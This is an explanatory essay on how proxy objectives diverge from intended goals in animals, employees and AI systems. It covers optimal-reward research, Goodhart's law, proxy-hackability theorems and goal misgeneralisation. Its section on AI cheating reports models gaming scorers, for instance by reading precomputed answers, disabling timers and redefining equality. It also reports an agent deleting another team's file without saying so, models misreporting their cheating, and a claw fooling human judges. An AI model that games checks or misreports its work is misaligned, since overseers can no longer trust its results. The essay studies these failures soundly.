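The difference is largest in a third experiment. A simulated bird lives in three short dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird cannot see a worm until it reaches the end of the corridor, and it does not remember which corridors it has just checked. It builds a model of the world and plans with it, but in that model food may appear wherever the bird has found it before.

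Singh and colleagues considered rewards that combine eating with a bonus for novelty. The bonus is proportional to 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. It is zero for an action the bird has just taken and grows the longer the bird goes without repeating it. In the best combination, the weight on novelty was 0.989 and the weight on eating was 0.147.

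| Reward | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and novelty | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating worms does worse than one that receives no reward, because it gets stuck waiting for food where its model wrongly predicts some. A reward for novelty keeps it moving between corridors.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compared this bird with one that could remember which corridors it had checked and plan accordingly. Over a longer run, the forgetful bird with the best reward ate 65% as many worms as the bird with memory, so a good proxy made up for much of the missing memory, but not all of it.

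They also varied how far ahead the bird could plan, this time letting it see the worm. Suppose the bird considers only the next three steps and the worm is six steps away. If only eating has value, every plan it considers is worth zero, so it chooses at random. With a reward for novelty, some plans are worth more than others, and the bird searches systematically until the worm is within three steps.

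The benefit of the novelty reward depended on how far ahead the bird could plan. If it did not plan at all, no reward could help, because it never used the reward to choose an action. If it could plan eight or more steps ahead, it could always find a route to the worm, and rewarding only worms was already optimal. Between these extremes, the best reward helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from having an objective different from its designer's. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels's result that an agent that understands its signals should care only about success.

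When an agent can plan only a short way ahead, designers often score the states where its plans stop, as a chess program does when it counts the remaining pieces. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) compares this approach with changing the reward. For many planners, a suitable reward can reproduce the effect of any such scores, but some rewards have effects that no scores can reproduce.

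Another common method is to add "shaping" rewards, which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the long run. Singh and colleagues point out that the influence of these rewards fades as the learner gains experience. Such rewards would not help the forgetful bird, which needs to keep exploring all its life.

### A reward constructed to match fitness

In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) instead propose rewarding agents for fitness itself. Searching for the best reward takes a lot of computation, because testing each candidate means running a whole population of learners for their full lifetimes. The best reward also changes when many agents learn at once, since each agent is part of the others' environment.

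Their alternative is a fixed reward based on the survival of an agent's genes. At each step, an agent receives a reward for every living agent, including itself, in proportion to the genes they share. An agent with two living children that each carry half of its genes would receive 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Its last reward also includes credit for relatives that outlive it. An agent can therefore gain by helping relatives, as in Hamilton's rule. In two simple simulated environments, agents trained with this reward survived and reproduced better than agents produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm.

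This result is consistent with the experiments with proxies. Abrantes and colleagues compared their method with an evolutionary algorithm, not with the best proxy for the same learner. They also state that their reward is not guaranteed to be the best one in Singh's sense. Their reward ensures that an agent will have high fitness if it succeeds in maximising that reward. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward that produces the most fitness when a particular learner tries to maximise it and partly fails.

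The proposal also works only in a simulation, where a program can count every agent's surviving relatives at each step. No animal has access to that count, so a mayfly has to rely on a cue such as polarised light.

### The price of a good proxy

A proxy that makes up for an agent's limits can become harmful when those limits change. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, the best utility for eating is one third when the agent has to guess how dangerous it is to refuse a meal. If the agent later learns the true danger but still likes food as much as before, it will accept every meal, however risky, and its success rate will fall.

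| | Agent guesses; refusing gives a 1 in 3 chance | Agent knows; refusing gives a 1 in 3 chance | Agent guesses; refusing gives a 2 in 3 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No utility for eating | 50% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Utility of one third for eating | 52.5% | 50% | 59.9% |

Better information reduces the success of the agent with the proxy from 52.5% to 50%, although it helps the agent that cares only about success. In the last column, the environment has changed instead so that going without food is safer, and the agent that likes food for its own sake now takes too many risks to get it. Evolutionary traps are also failures caused by a change in the environment.

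Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how much a reward function's success depends on the learner. They used a version of the Hungry-Thirsty world with short lives of 200 steps and ranked 5,196 reward functions by how long each one kept a learner's hunger satisfied. They then changed a single setting, such as how much the learner valued later rewards or how quickly it updated its estimates, and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A reward function's success with one learner therefore barely predicted its success with a slightly different one.

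Changing the learning algorithm could have an even larger effect. With one reward function, the learner was not hungry for an average of 232,055 steps out of a million under one algorithm, but for only 107 steps under another. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms, and for two of them the best of 107 reward functions was the plain one, which rewards the learner only for not being hungry. People wrote these functions by hand, so a wider search might have found a better proxy. Still, the result shows that a proxy that helps one learner can be worse than no proxy for another.

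Their study also includes a reward that fails when the environment changes. It gives 0.5 a step to a learner that is hungry but not thirsty, and 1 to a learner that is neither. On a smaller grid, this reward works when food and water are in neighbouring corners, three steps apart. When they are in opposite corners, nine steps apart, the learner gives up more reward on the trip to the food than it gains by eating. It therefore maximises its reward by staying at the water and drinking, which produces no fitness.

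Some proxies still work in new conditions. In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, an agent had to cross a grid with a dark room in the middle, where it could not tell two squares apart. When rewarded only for food, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side. The best reward included a penalty for being in places where the agent's predictions were often wrong, so it walked around the room. Sorg and colleagues then moved the agent to a grid that had no dark room but had a powerful fan, which its model also could not represent. With the reward from the first grid, the agent ate 78 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 81 for the best reward found for the second grid and 34 for rewarding food alone. The penalty still worked because the agent still had a poor model of one part of its world and could still do well by avoiding that part.

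## Designers who specify the wrong objective

Singh, Sorg and their colleagues could define fitness exactly, so they could check whether a proxy produced more of it. Employers and programmers usually can't do this. They start with only an intention, which they have to turn into a pay rule or a reward before an agent can work towards it.

An employee or a machine has three objectives attached to it. The intended objective is what the designer wants, the specified objective is the rule the designer writes down and applies, and the operative objective is what the behaviour actually maximises. Suppose a bus company wants to get its passengers home on time and pays drivers a bonus for reaching the last stop punctually. A driver who drives past crowded stops is doing what the rule rewards, so the company should change the rule. If a driver instead ignores the bonus and drives slowly out of habit,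 a better rule may change nothing, because the driver isn't acting on the rule.

### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

The management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples of badly designed rewards in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities hope that professors will teach well but promote them for research. One insurance company judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complain only when they are paid too little, so the staff learned to pay doubtful claims.

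Kerr thought managers often blame their staff's character for behaviour that the managers' own rules reward. He traced many bad rules to a preference for what is easy to see and count, but he also listed hypocrisy as a cause. For example, a university that says it values teaching but promotes people for research may really want research, in which case its promotion rule matches its intention and only its public statements are wrong. Kerr's evidence is mostly individual cases, so it shows that such rules exist in many kinds of organisation but not how common they are.

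Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, appoints an agent to act on the principal's behalf, but the agent has other interests. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) treats AI alignment as a problem with the same structure. One of its examples is an estate agent who would rather sell a house quickly than wait for the best price. If the commission is 3% and waiting another month would add $10,000 to the price, the owner would gain $9,700 by waiting and the estate agent only $300.

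A difference in interests causes trouble only when the agent has information that the principal lacks. LaCroix cites the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, who point out that a principal with all the agent's information could write a contract that controlled the agent completely. The homeowner can't do this because only the estate agent knows how many buyers are likely to appear next month.

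In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks. A school can measure its pupils' test scores more easily than their curiosity, for example, so a bonus for scores may draw a teacher's time away from everything else. Suppose an employee has ten hours to divide between measured work *m* and unmeasured work *u*, and the value of the result is √(*mu*), so each kind of work is useless without the other. An employee paid only for *m* spends all ten hours on it. An employee on flat pay has no financial reason to favour either kind and may be willing to split the time evenly if the employer asks.

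| Pay | Hours of *m* | Hours of *u* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| For *m* alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| For *m* alone, and the employee works twice as long | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat, with an even split | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flat, and the employee works only six hours | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Flat pay is better here even if it makes the employee work less. Holmström and Milgrom showed that it can be the best contract even when the employer measures one task perfectly, provided that another essential task goes unmeasured and that people will do some work without a bonus. If they would do none, flat pay would produce nothing either.

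The result also depends on how the two kinds of work combine. If the true value were *m* + *u*, paying for *m* alone would produce the maximum of 10, although the employee would still neglect *u* completely. Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy is to put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another. The employer can then pay a bonus in the first job without taking anyone's time away from the second.

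### Robots and the market

McFarland and Bösser applied the ethologist's two functions to robots in 1993. In their account, the market acts like natural selection, because makers change or abandon robots that do not sell. But while animals inherit their goal functions, a designer has to write one by hand for the first version of a robot, before any customer has tried it.

Their main example is a robot that divides its time between recharging its battery, washing and putting away dishes, cleaning floors and cleaning windows. Times Higher Education's *Tin men in pinnies* (1995) describes a design in which each activity has its own utility function. The designer weights these and combines them into one goal function, which the robot uses to decide what to do next. The robot needs no elaborate reasoning because the designer has already made the difficult judgements in choosing the weights. If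 the designer gives recharging too little weight, the robot will stop in the middle of the kitchen with a flat battery, and if the weight is too high, it will seldom leave the socket.

McFarland expected that the resources a robot needs to stay in operation would shape its sensors and motors as well as its decisions. But a robot can keep itself running without being useful to anyone. Sales are also only a proxy for usefulness, because buyers judge a robot by what they notice. A model that cleans the middle of the floor and pushes dust under the sofa may sell well.

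Benedict St Johnston, the Edinburgh robotics researcher who wrote the review, objected that the method would not cope with real complexity. The goal function is already complicated and slow to compute with four activities. Each of those activities is also far too difficult for a robot to treat as a single unit, so housework would have to be divided into many simple skills. McFarland and Bösser accepted that a robot could weigh only a few activities at a time and proposed a review procedure to narrow down the candidates, but St Johnston complained that they never explained how it would work.

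The number of weights grows quickly with the number of needs. A quadratic goal function that includes the square of every need and the product of every pair requires 10 weights for four needs and 210 for twenty. St Johnston also noticed that the design left out some bad outcomes, such as getting lost or trying to wash a paper plate. Designers still have to identify such omissions themselves, even though computer vision has improved enormously since 1995 and a robot can now tell plates from other objects.

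In *Utility and rational decision-making*, Wahde writes that designing utility functions by hand becomes unmanageable beyond a few behaviours, because the designer has to work out how useful each behaviour is in every relevant situation. Wahde and co-workers instead let artificial evolution set the functions, which are usually polynomials in quantities such as a sensor reading or an internal variable similar to a hormone level.

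Evolution can set most of the weights for the designer, but someone still has to write the score it selects by. Counting deliveries and collisions is easier than weighing every possible choice between them. But leaving something out of the score can do just as much damage. If experimenters scored a robot only by how fast its wheels turned, evolution could produce one that spun on the spot.

### Goodhart's law

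Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when an authority uses them for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, where officials had hoped to steer the money supply by relying on its past relationship with interest rates, and the relationship stopped holding. People now call this Goodhart's law and apply it to any measure used as a goal.

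David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants in 2018, which differ in why the measure fails.

| Variant | Why the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A very high score is partly luck | The applicant with the best test result is usually less able than the result suggests |
| Extremal | The measure followed the goal only over the usual range | A gull prefers a giant wooden egg |
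| Causal | Raising the measure does not raise the goal | Children in homes with many books read well, but posting books to other homes may not help |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims manipulates the measure | A cuckoo chick sounds like a whole brood of warblers |

The regressional variant is the mildest. Suppose that ability and luck vary equally, that both follow bell curves, and that an applicant scores 20 points above average. The applicant's expected ability is only 10 points above average. The employer will be disappointed but should still hire the top scorer, since no other applicant has better prospects. In the other three variants, optimising the measure harder can leave the designer worse off than not optimising it at all.

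A programmer who edits the tests instead of fixing the program is an example of the causal variant. The tests used to pass because the program worked, but now they pass because the programmer changed them.

### What the proxy theorems prove

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when a designer leaves something out of a machine's objective. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The designer gives the machine a proxy objective that increases with some of the attributes and omits the others. They proved that if the machine keeps improving the proxy until it settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

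The machine takes resources from the missing attributes because using those resources elsewhere raises the proxy, and removing them from the missing attributes does not lower it. The employee paid for *m* takes every hour from *u* for the same reason.

How much this matters depends on the person's utility function. If utility is √(*mu*), losing *u* reduces it to zero, but if utility is *m* + *u*, the gain in *m* makes up for the loss. A second theorem gives the general condition. If all the affordable states that reach a given level of utility stay within fixed limits, so that no attribute can fall indefinitely while others compensate, then any incomplete proxy eventually takes the person below that level, provided the missing attributes can fall far enough. If compensation is always possible, the theorem no longer guarantees this fall.

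One possible remedy in the model is to have the machine leave unmentioned attributes as they are. Suppose the employee starts with 2 hours of *m* and 3 of *u*, worth √6 or about 2.4, and has 5 hours to spare. If all 5 go into *m* and *u* stays at 3, the value rises to √21, about 4.6. But this requires someone to monitor *u*, which the employer could not do. The other remedy is to revise the proxy along the way, for instance by asking for *m* in the first five hours and *u* in the next five, which would bring the value to 5.

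Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger studied a broader question in 2022, which includes proxies that mention everything but weigh it wrongly. Let *J*₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward when an agent follows the policy π, and let *J*₂(π) be the expected total of the proxy. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

*J*₂(π′) > *J*₂(π) and *J*₁(π′) < *J*₁(π).

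That is, some change of policy improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

Suppose a robot can clean for up to eight hours a day. The owner values *k* hours in the kitchen and *l* hours in the living room at 2*k* + *l*, but the designer specifies a reward of 3*k* + *l*. If the robot switches from 4 hours in the kitchen and 3 in the living room to 5 hours in the kitchen and 0.5 in the living room, its specified reward rises from 15 to 15.5, while the value to the owner falls from 11 to 10.5. Any other error in the relative weights would allow a similar switch.

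Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. Suppose an agent can choose among all policies, including those that mix actions at random in any proportion. Then, unless the true reward gives every policy the same value, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Unless the two rewards' weights agree, some small change in policy raises one sum and lowers the other.

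The theorem depends on that freedom to make small adjustments. If the cleaning robot can only stay in its dock, clean the kitchen for four hours, or clean both rooms for four hours each, a proxy that counts only kitchen hours is unhackable. It scores the three options 0, 4 and 4, while the owner values them at 0, 8 and 12. The proxy ties the last two, but it never ranks a worse option above a better one. Skalse and colleagues proved that useful proxies of this kind exist whenever the agent has a finite set of policies that differ in what they do.

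A proxy can be hackable in this sense without ever causing harm. For example, a robot that fully maximises 3*k* + *l* spends all eight hours in the kitchen, which is also best for the owner. The theorem rules out a guarantee that every improvement in the proxy is harmless, but it doesn't show how bad the worst case is or whether an agent will find it. Researchers have to observe real systems to learn that.

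### How often AI agents cheat

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports tests of OpenAI's o3 on programming and research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so it appeared to take almost no time. In another task, o3 redefined equality between results, so every comparison succeeded.

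How often o3 hacked its reward depended heavily on the task. METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, although those tasks were also harder. These figures are probably too low, since METR used two methods to find cheating and each missed cases that the other caught.

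METR paid human testers more for better scores, yet knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. A few people found simpler methods, such as starting the clock late.

METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat on one of the tasks, with 20 runs for each wording. Rogero (2026) reports the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the model from planning to cheat.

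More recent evidence is somewhat more favourable to instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs individually. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the system that ran the test. The prohibitions corrected part of the specified objective but did not rule out every way to cheat.

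The widest recent comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect.

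| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

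In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The instruction mentioned free space but not the other team's work, so the agent sacrificed that work to gain space, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would predict.

Each model had so few runs that the rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order of the best models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between them and the worst. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheats much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Claude Opus 5, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating a good deal. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train models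 on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

More capable models do not reliably cheat more or less than weaker ones. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, with no clear trend as capability rose. Rogero describes another study in which more capable models cheated less, and two that mostly found the opposite, with exceptions for particular developers.

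Asking models to report their own cheating does not work well either. In AISI's tests, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and often said it was allowed. In some of these cases, they may have misunderstood the rules.

How often an agent cheats depends on its surroundings as well as the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see what their teammates had submitted. When the rules said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had visibly rejected the cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat. The cheating rate measured on single agents may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves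 in a team.

Cheating also makes it difficult to measure a model's ability. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same standard software. METR estimates ability by how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

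These studies measured different things, so their rates aren't directly comparable. AISI counted attempts, Kouremetis also counted passes obtained by cheating, and Gray Swan included damage to third parties. All of them used artificial tasks. Rogero cites an analysis in which the research group Transluce searched real sessions with coding assistants for false reports of success and attempts to weaken oversight. Transluce judged nearly 2% of the sessions to be severe cases.

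### Learning the objective from people

If designers can't write down what they want, a machine might learn it from their reactions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes using a person's feedback to train one system, the reward model, to predict how that person would judge an outcome. A second system is then rewarded according to these predictions, and learns through reinforcement learning how to achieve the outcomes the person wants.

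Judging outcomes is less work than showing the machine what to do. A person can often recognise a good result without being able to produce one. They also don't have to work out which earlier steps made the result good, because the learning algorithm does this. The reward model learns from a sample of outcomes, so nobody has to score everything the machine does.

Leike and colleagues argue that if acceptable behaviour is possible at all, a suitable reward function must exist, because it could assign 1 to every acceptable course of events and 0 to every other. This construction, like fitting a function to everything an animal did yesterday, doesn't show how to find the function in advance. Their proposal therefore rests on the stated assumptions that a machine can learn a person's intentions accurately enough and that, for many of the tasks that matter, judging outcomes is easier than producing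 them.

The second assumption can fail because checking a bare yes or no to a hard question may take as much work as answering it, though an explanation would help. People also judge by what they can see. In an early experiment that Rogero mentions, a simulated claw was supposed to grasp a ball, and its reward came from human judgement. It learned to hover in front of the ball so that, to a human observer, it appeared to have grasped it.

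Leike and colleagues hope to extend people's judgement by using trained agents to help evaluate new ones. A person might be unable to judge a long program alone, but could do so with one assistant that tests it and another that summarises how it works. The assistants' errors would then affect the new agent's reward.

A reward model can also learn an accidental feature of what people like. OpenAI trained one to encourage a "nerdy" personality in its chatbot, and the model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, though nobody had intended this or written a rule for it. As Rogero recounts, the chatbots learned to mention these creatures, and OpenAI strengthened the habit by using some of their answers to train later versions.

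Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how such errors grow under pressure in 2022. Since human judgements are expensive, they let a large reward model stand in for the human judge and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then had a language model write *n* answers to each question and chose the one that the small reward model scored highest. The true quality of the chosen answer, measured from its starting level, closely followed

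*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from what the model would normally write, and α and β are constants. The square of *d* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality rises until *d* is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and reaches 1. When *d* is 3, at about 22,000 answers, quality has fallen back to 0.75 even though the small reward model's own score is still rising. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline in their experiments but did not remove it.

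A designer can also use a second system to detect and penalise cheating. METR warned in 2025 that this changes the specified objective to scoring highly without being caught, which rewards subtler cheating. It suggested using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them, so that those cheats no longer raise the score. This would also keep developers from reinforcing successful cheats, which Anthropic found can lead to much wider misbehaviour.

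Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a machine should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definitive statement of it. Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later comes to lava. The designer never considered lava, so the reward is not a reliable guide to how the robot should treat it. A robot that reasons about what the designer might have wanted can go round the lava. However, it will also be cautious about everything new, including harmless things, and it still needs reasonable assumptions about what people might want.

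None of these methods settles whose intentions a machine should learn when people disagree. Leike and colleagues deliberately leave the question out and consider one system with one user. A bus company's passengers, drivers and owners might give different feedback, and a reward model trained on all of it would have to weigh each group's feedback somehow.

LaCroix argues that robust alignment requires language, because conflicts between principals and agents arise mainly from missing information and nothing else conveys information so flexibly. He claims only that language is necessary, and METR's results show why it may not be enough. After o3 had planned to take the answer from the scoring system's memory, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

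## Trained systems that pursue something other than their training objective

A machine trained with a correct scoring rule may still pursue something other than what the rule rewards. Training uses the rule to adjust the machine but does not copy the rule into it. The trained machine acts on whatever the adjustments produced, and more than one objective could have earned the same scores.

### How training adjusts a network

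A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a training program repeats this cycle many times:

1. The network receives an observation *s* and gives each available action a probability.
2. The program draws an action *a* according to these probabilities and carries it out.
3. Separate code applies the designer's rule to the result and returns a reward *r*.
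4. The program changes each weight *w* by η*r* × ∂ln π(*a*|*s*)/∂*w*, where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the network gave to the action and η is a small constant.

The last step makes a rewarded action more likely in similar situations. The designer's rule affects this step only through the number *r*, so two rules that give the same rewards throughout training will produce exactly the same network if the starting weights and random draws are also the same.

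*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. The rewards would have been the same if the rule had been to reach anything red. In a new maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent may go to a door or to a red object.

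What it does there depends on how the network learns. Consider a tiny network, with invented numbers, that gives each object the score

*w*₁ × door + *w*₂ × colour.

Here "door" is 1 for a door and 0 for anything else, and "colour" is the strength of the signal from a red object and 0 for an object of any other colour. If two objects' scores differ by *d*, the network chooses the one with the higher score with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). In training it always chooses between a red door and a grey chair. Both weights start at zero, and each reward raises each weight in proportion to its signal. Training stops when the red door's score reaches 5.

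| Strength of the colour signal | Door weight *w*₁ | Colour weight *w*₂ | Training: chooses the red door over a grey chair | Test: chooses a blue door over a red chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 99% | 95% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 99% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 99% | 5% |

The reward was correct in every case, and the three networks did equally well in training. The network that could detect colour most easily learned to go to red things. An observer who cannot tell whether a bird maximises sweetness or energy faces a similar ambiguity, but here the ambiguity also determines which objective the agent acquires.

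### Base, mesa- and behavioural objectives

Hubinger and colleagues separate three objectives:

- **Base objective:** the criterion by which the training process chooses between possible networks. In reinforcement learning this is usually the expected total reward, so it corresponds to the specified objective.
- **Mesa-objective:** the criterion by which a trained network chooses between its own possible outputs or plans. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) A network has one only if it searches through options and compares them by a standard that it represents internally.
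- **Behavioural objective:** the objective that the system appears to optimise, or more exactly the one that a perfect method of inferring rewards from behaviour would recover. This is the operative objective.

The year before, Leike and colleagues had described a "reward-result gap" in their work on learning rewards from people. Hubinger and colleagues explain this as the difference between the reward model that trains an agent and the reward function that a perfect method would infer from the agent's behaviour. It is therefore a gap between the base and behavioural objectives. Leike and colleagues also argued that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for, but this is true only when there is no such gap.

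Hubinger and colleagues call the task of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective "inner alignment", and the task of matching the base objective to the designer's intentions "outer alignment". A wrong mesa-objective can cause a reward-result gap. An agent made up entirely of learned habits has no mesa-objective, but it can also have such a gap.

As with the marble in the bowl, behaviour alone can't show that a network has a mesa-objective, because that depends on the network's internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the conditions under which training produces networks that search were very poorly understood.

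### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on this problem uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, so the reward matched the intended goal. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

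In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels. This rate overstates how often the agent was looking for the coin, because an agent can run into one on its way somewhere else. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the entire difference. The trained agent also continued past coins it had not happened to touch.

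When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more often in the test, and doing so in more levels helped further. Running to the right no longer reliably earned the reward in those levels, so training could favour agents that looked for the coin.

An agent can learn to pursue a proxy even when the proxy only imperfectly matches the training objective. In another experiment, an agent learned to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues also tried placing the cheese at different positions around the corner during training. The agent still relied on location until the region containing those positions was quite large.

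Agents can also come to value something that was only a means to reward. In a third game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

Langosco and colleagues found that the two parts of the CoinRun agent had learned different proxies. The part that chose actions had learned to move right, whereas the part that predicted future reward also relied on location. Even in an agent this simple, the network as a whole may not have pursued a single goal.

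*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports similar errors in other systems. In one game, agents collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. One agent was trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields even after all the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

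The researchers also found a version of the error in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. They showed it ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then works out a sum. Gopher asked the right questions when a sum had one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked for the value of 6. It had apparently learned to always ask a question before answering.

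Most of these experiments used small agents, and the researchers usually designed the tests to separate objectives that had coincided in training. The results therefore show that a correct reward can produce a wrong objective, but not how often this happens when researchers don't set it up.

### Whether reward itself becomes the goal

An agent might also learn to pursue reward itself. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents. On this view, reward is a tool that shapes the agent, not the target the agent optimises.

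Suppose a robot earns a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When it does, its network is processing the rubbish, the bin and the movement of its arm, so the training update strengthens the computations that connect them. The update does not give the robot an interest in the reward counter. The robot could come to value reward only if it already chose some actions because it expected them to be rewarded, since the update could then strengthen that way of choosing.

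Training selects agents that get high rewards, but Turner argued that this does not favour wanting reward over wanting anything else that goes along with reward in training. If every rewarded door is red, for example, training favours wanting reward, wanting doors and wanting red things equally. Turner also thought that a clever robot that wanted a clean room would have a reason not to press its reward button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead of the room.

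Shah and colleagues studied an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and was penalised repeatedly. It had access to its past rewards throughout, so an agent pursuing reward would have had the information it needed to stop following the bot.

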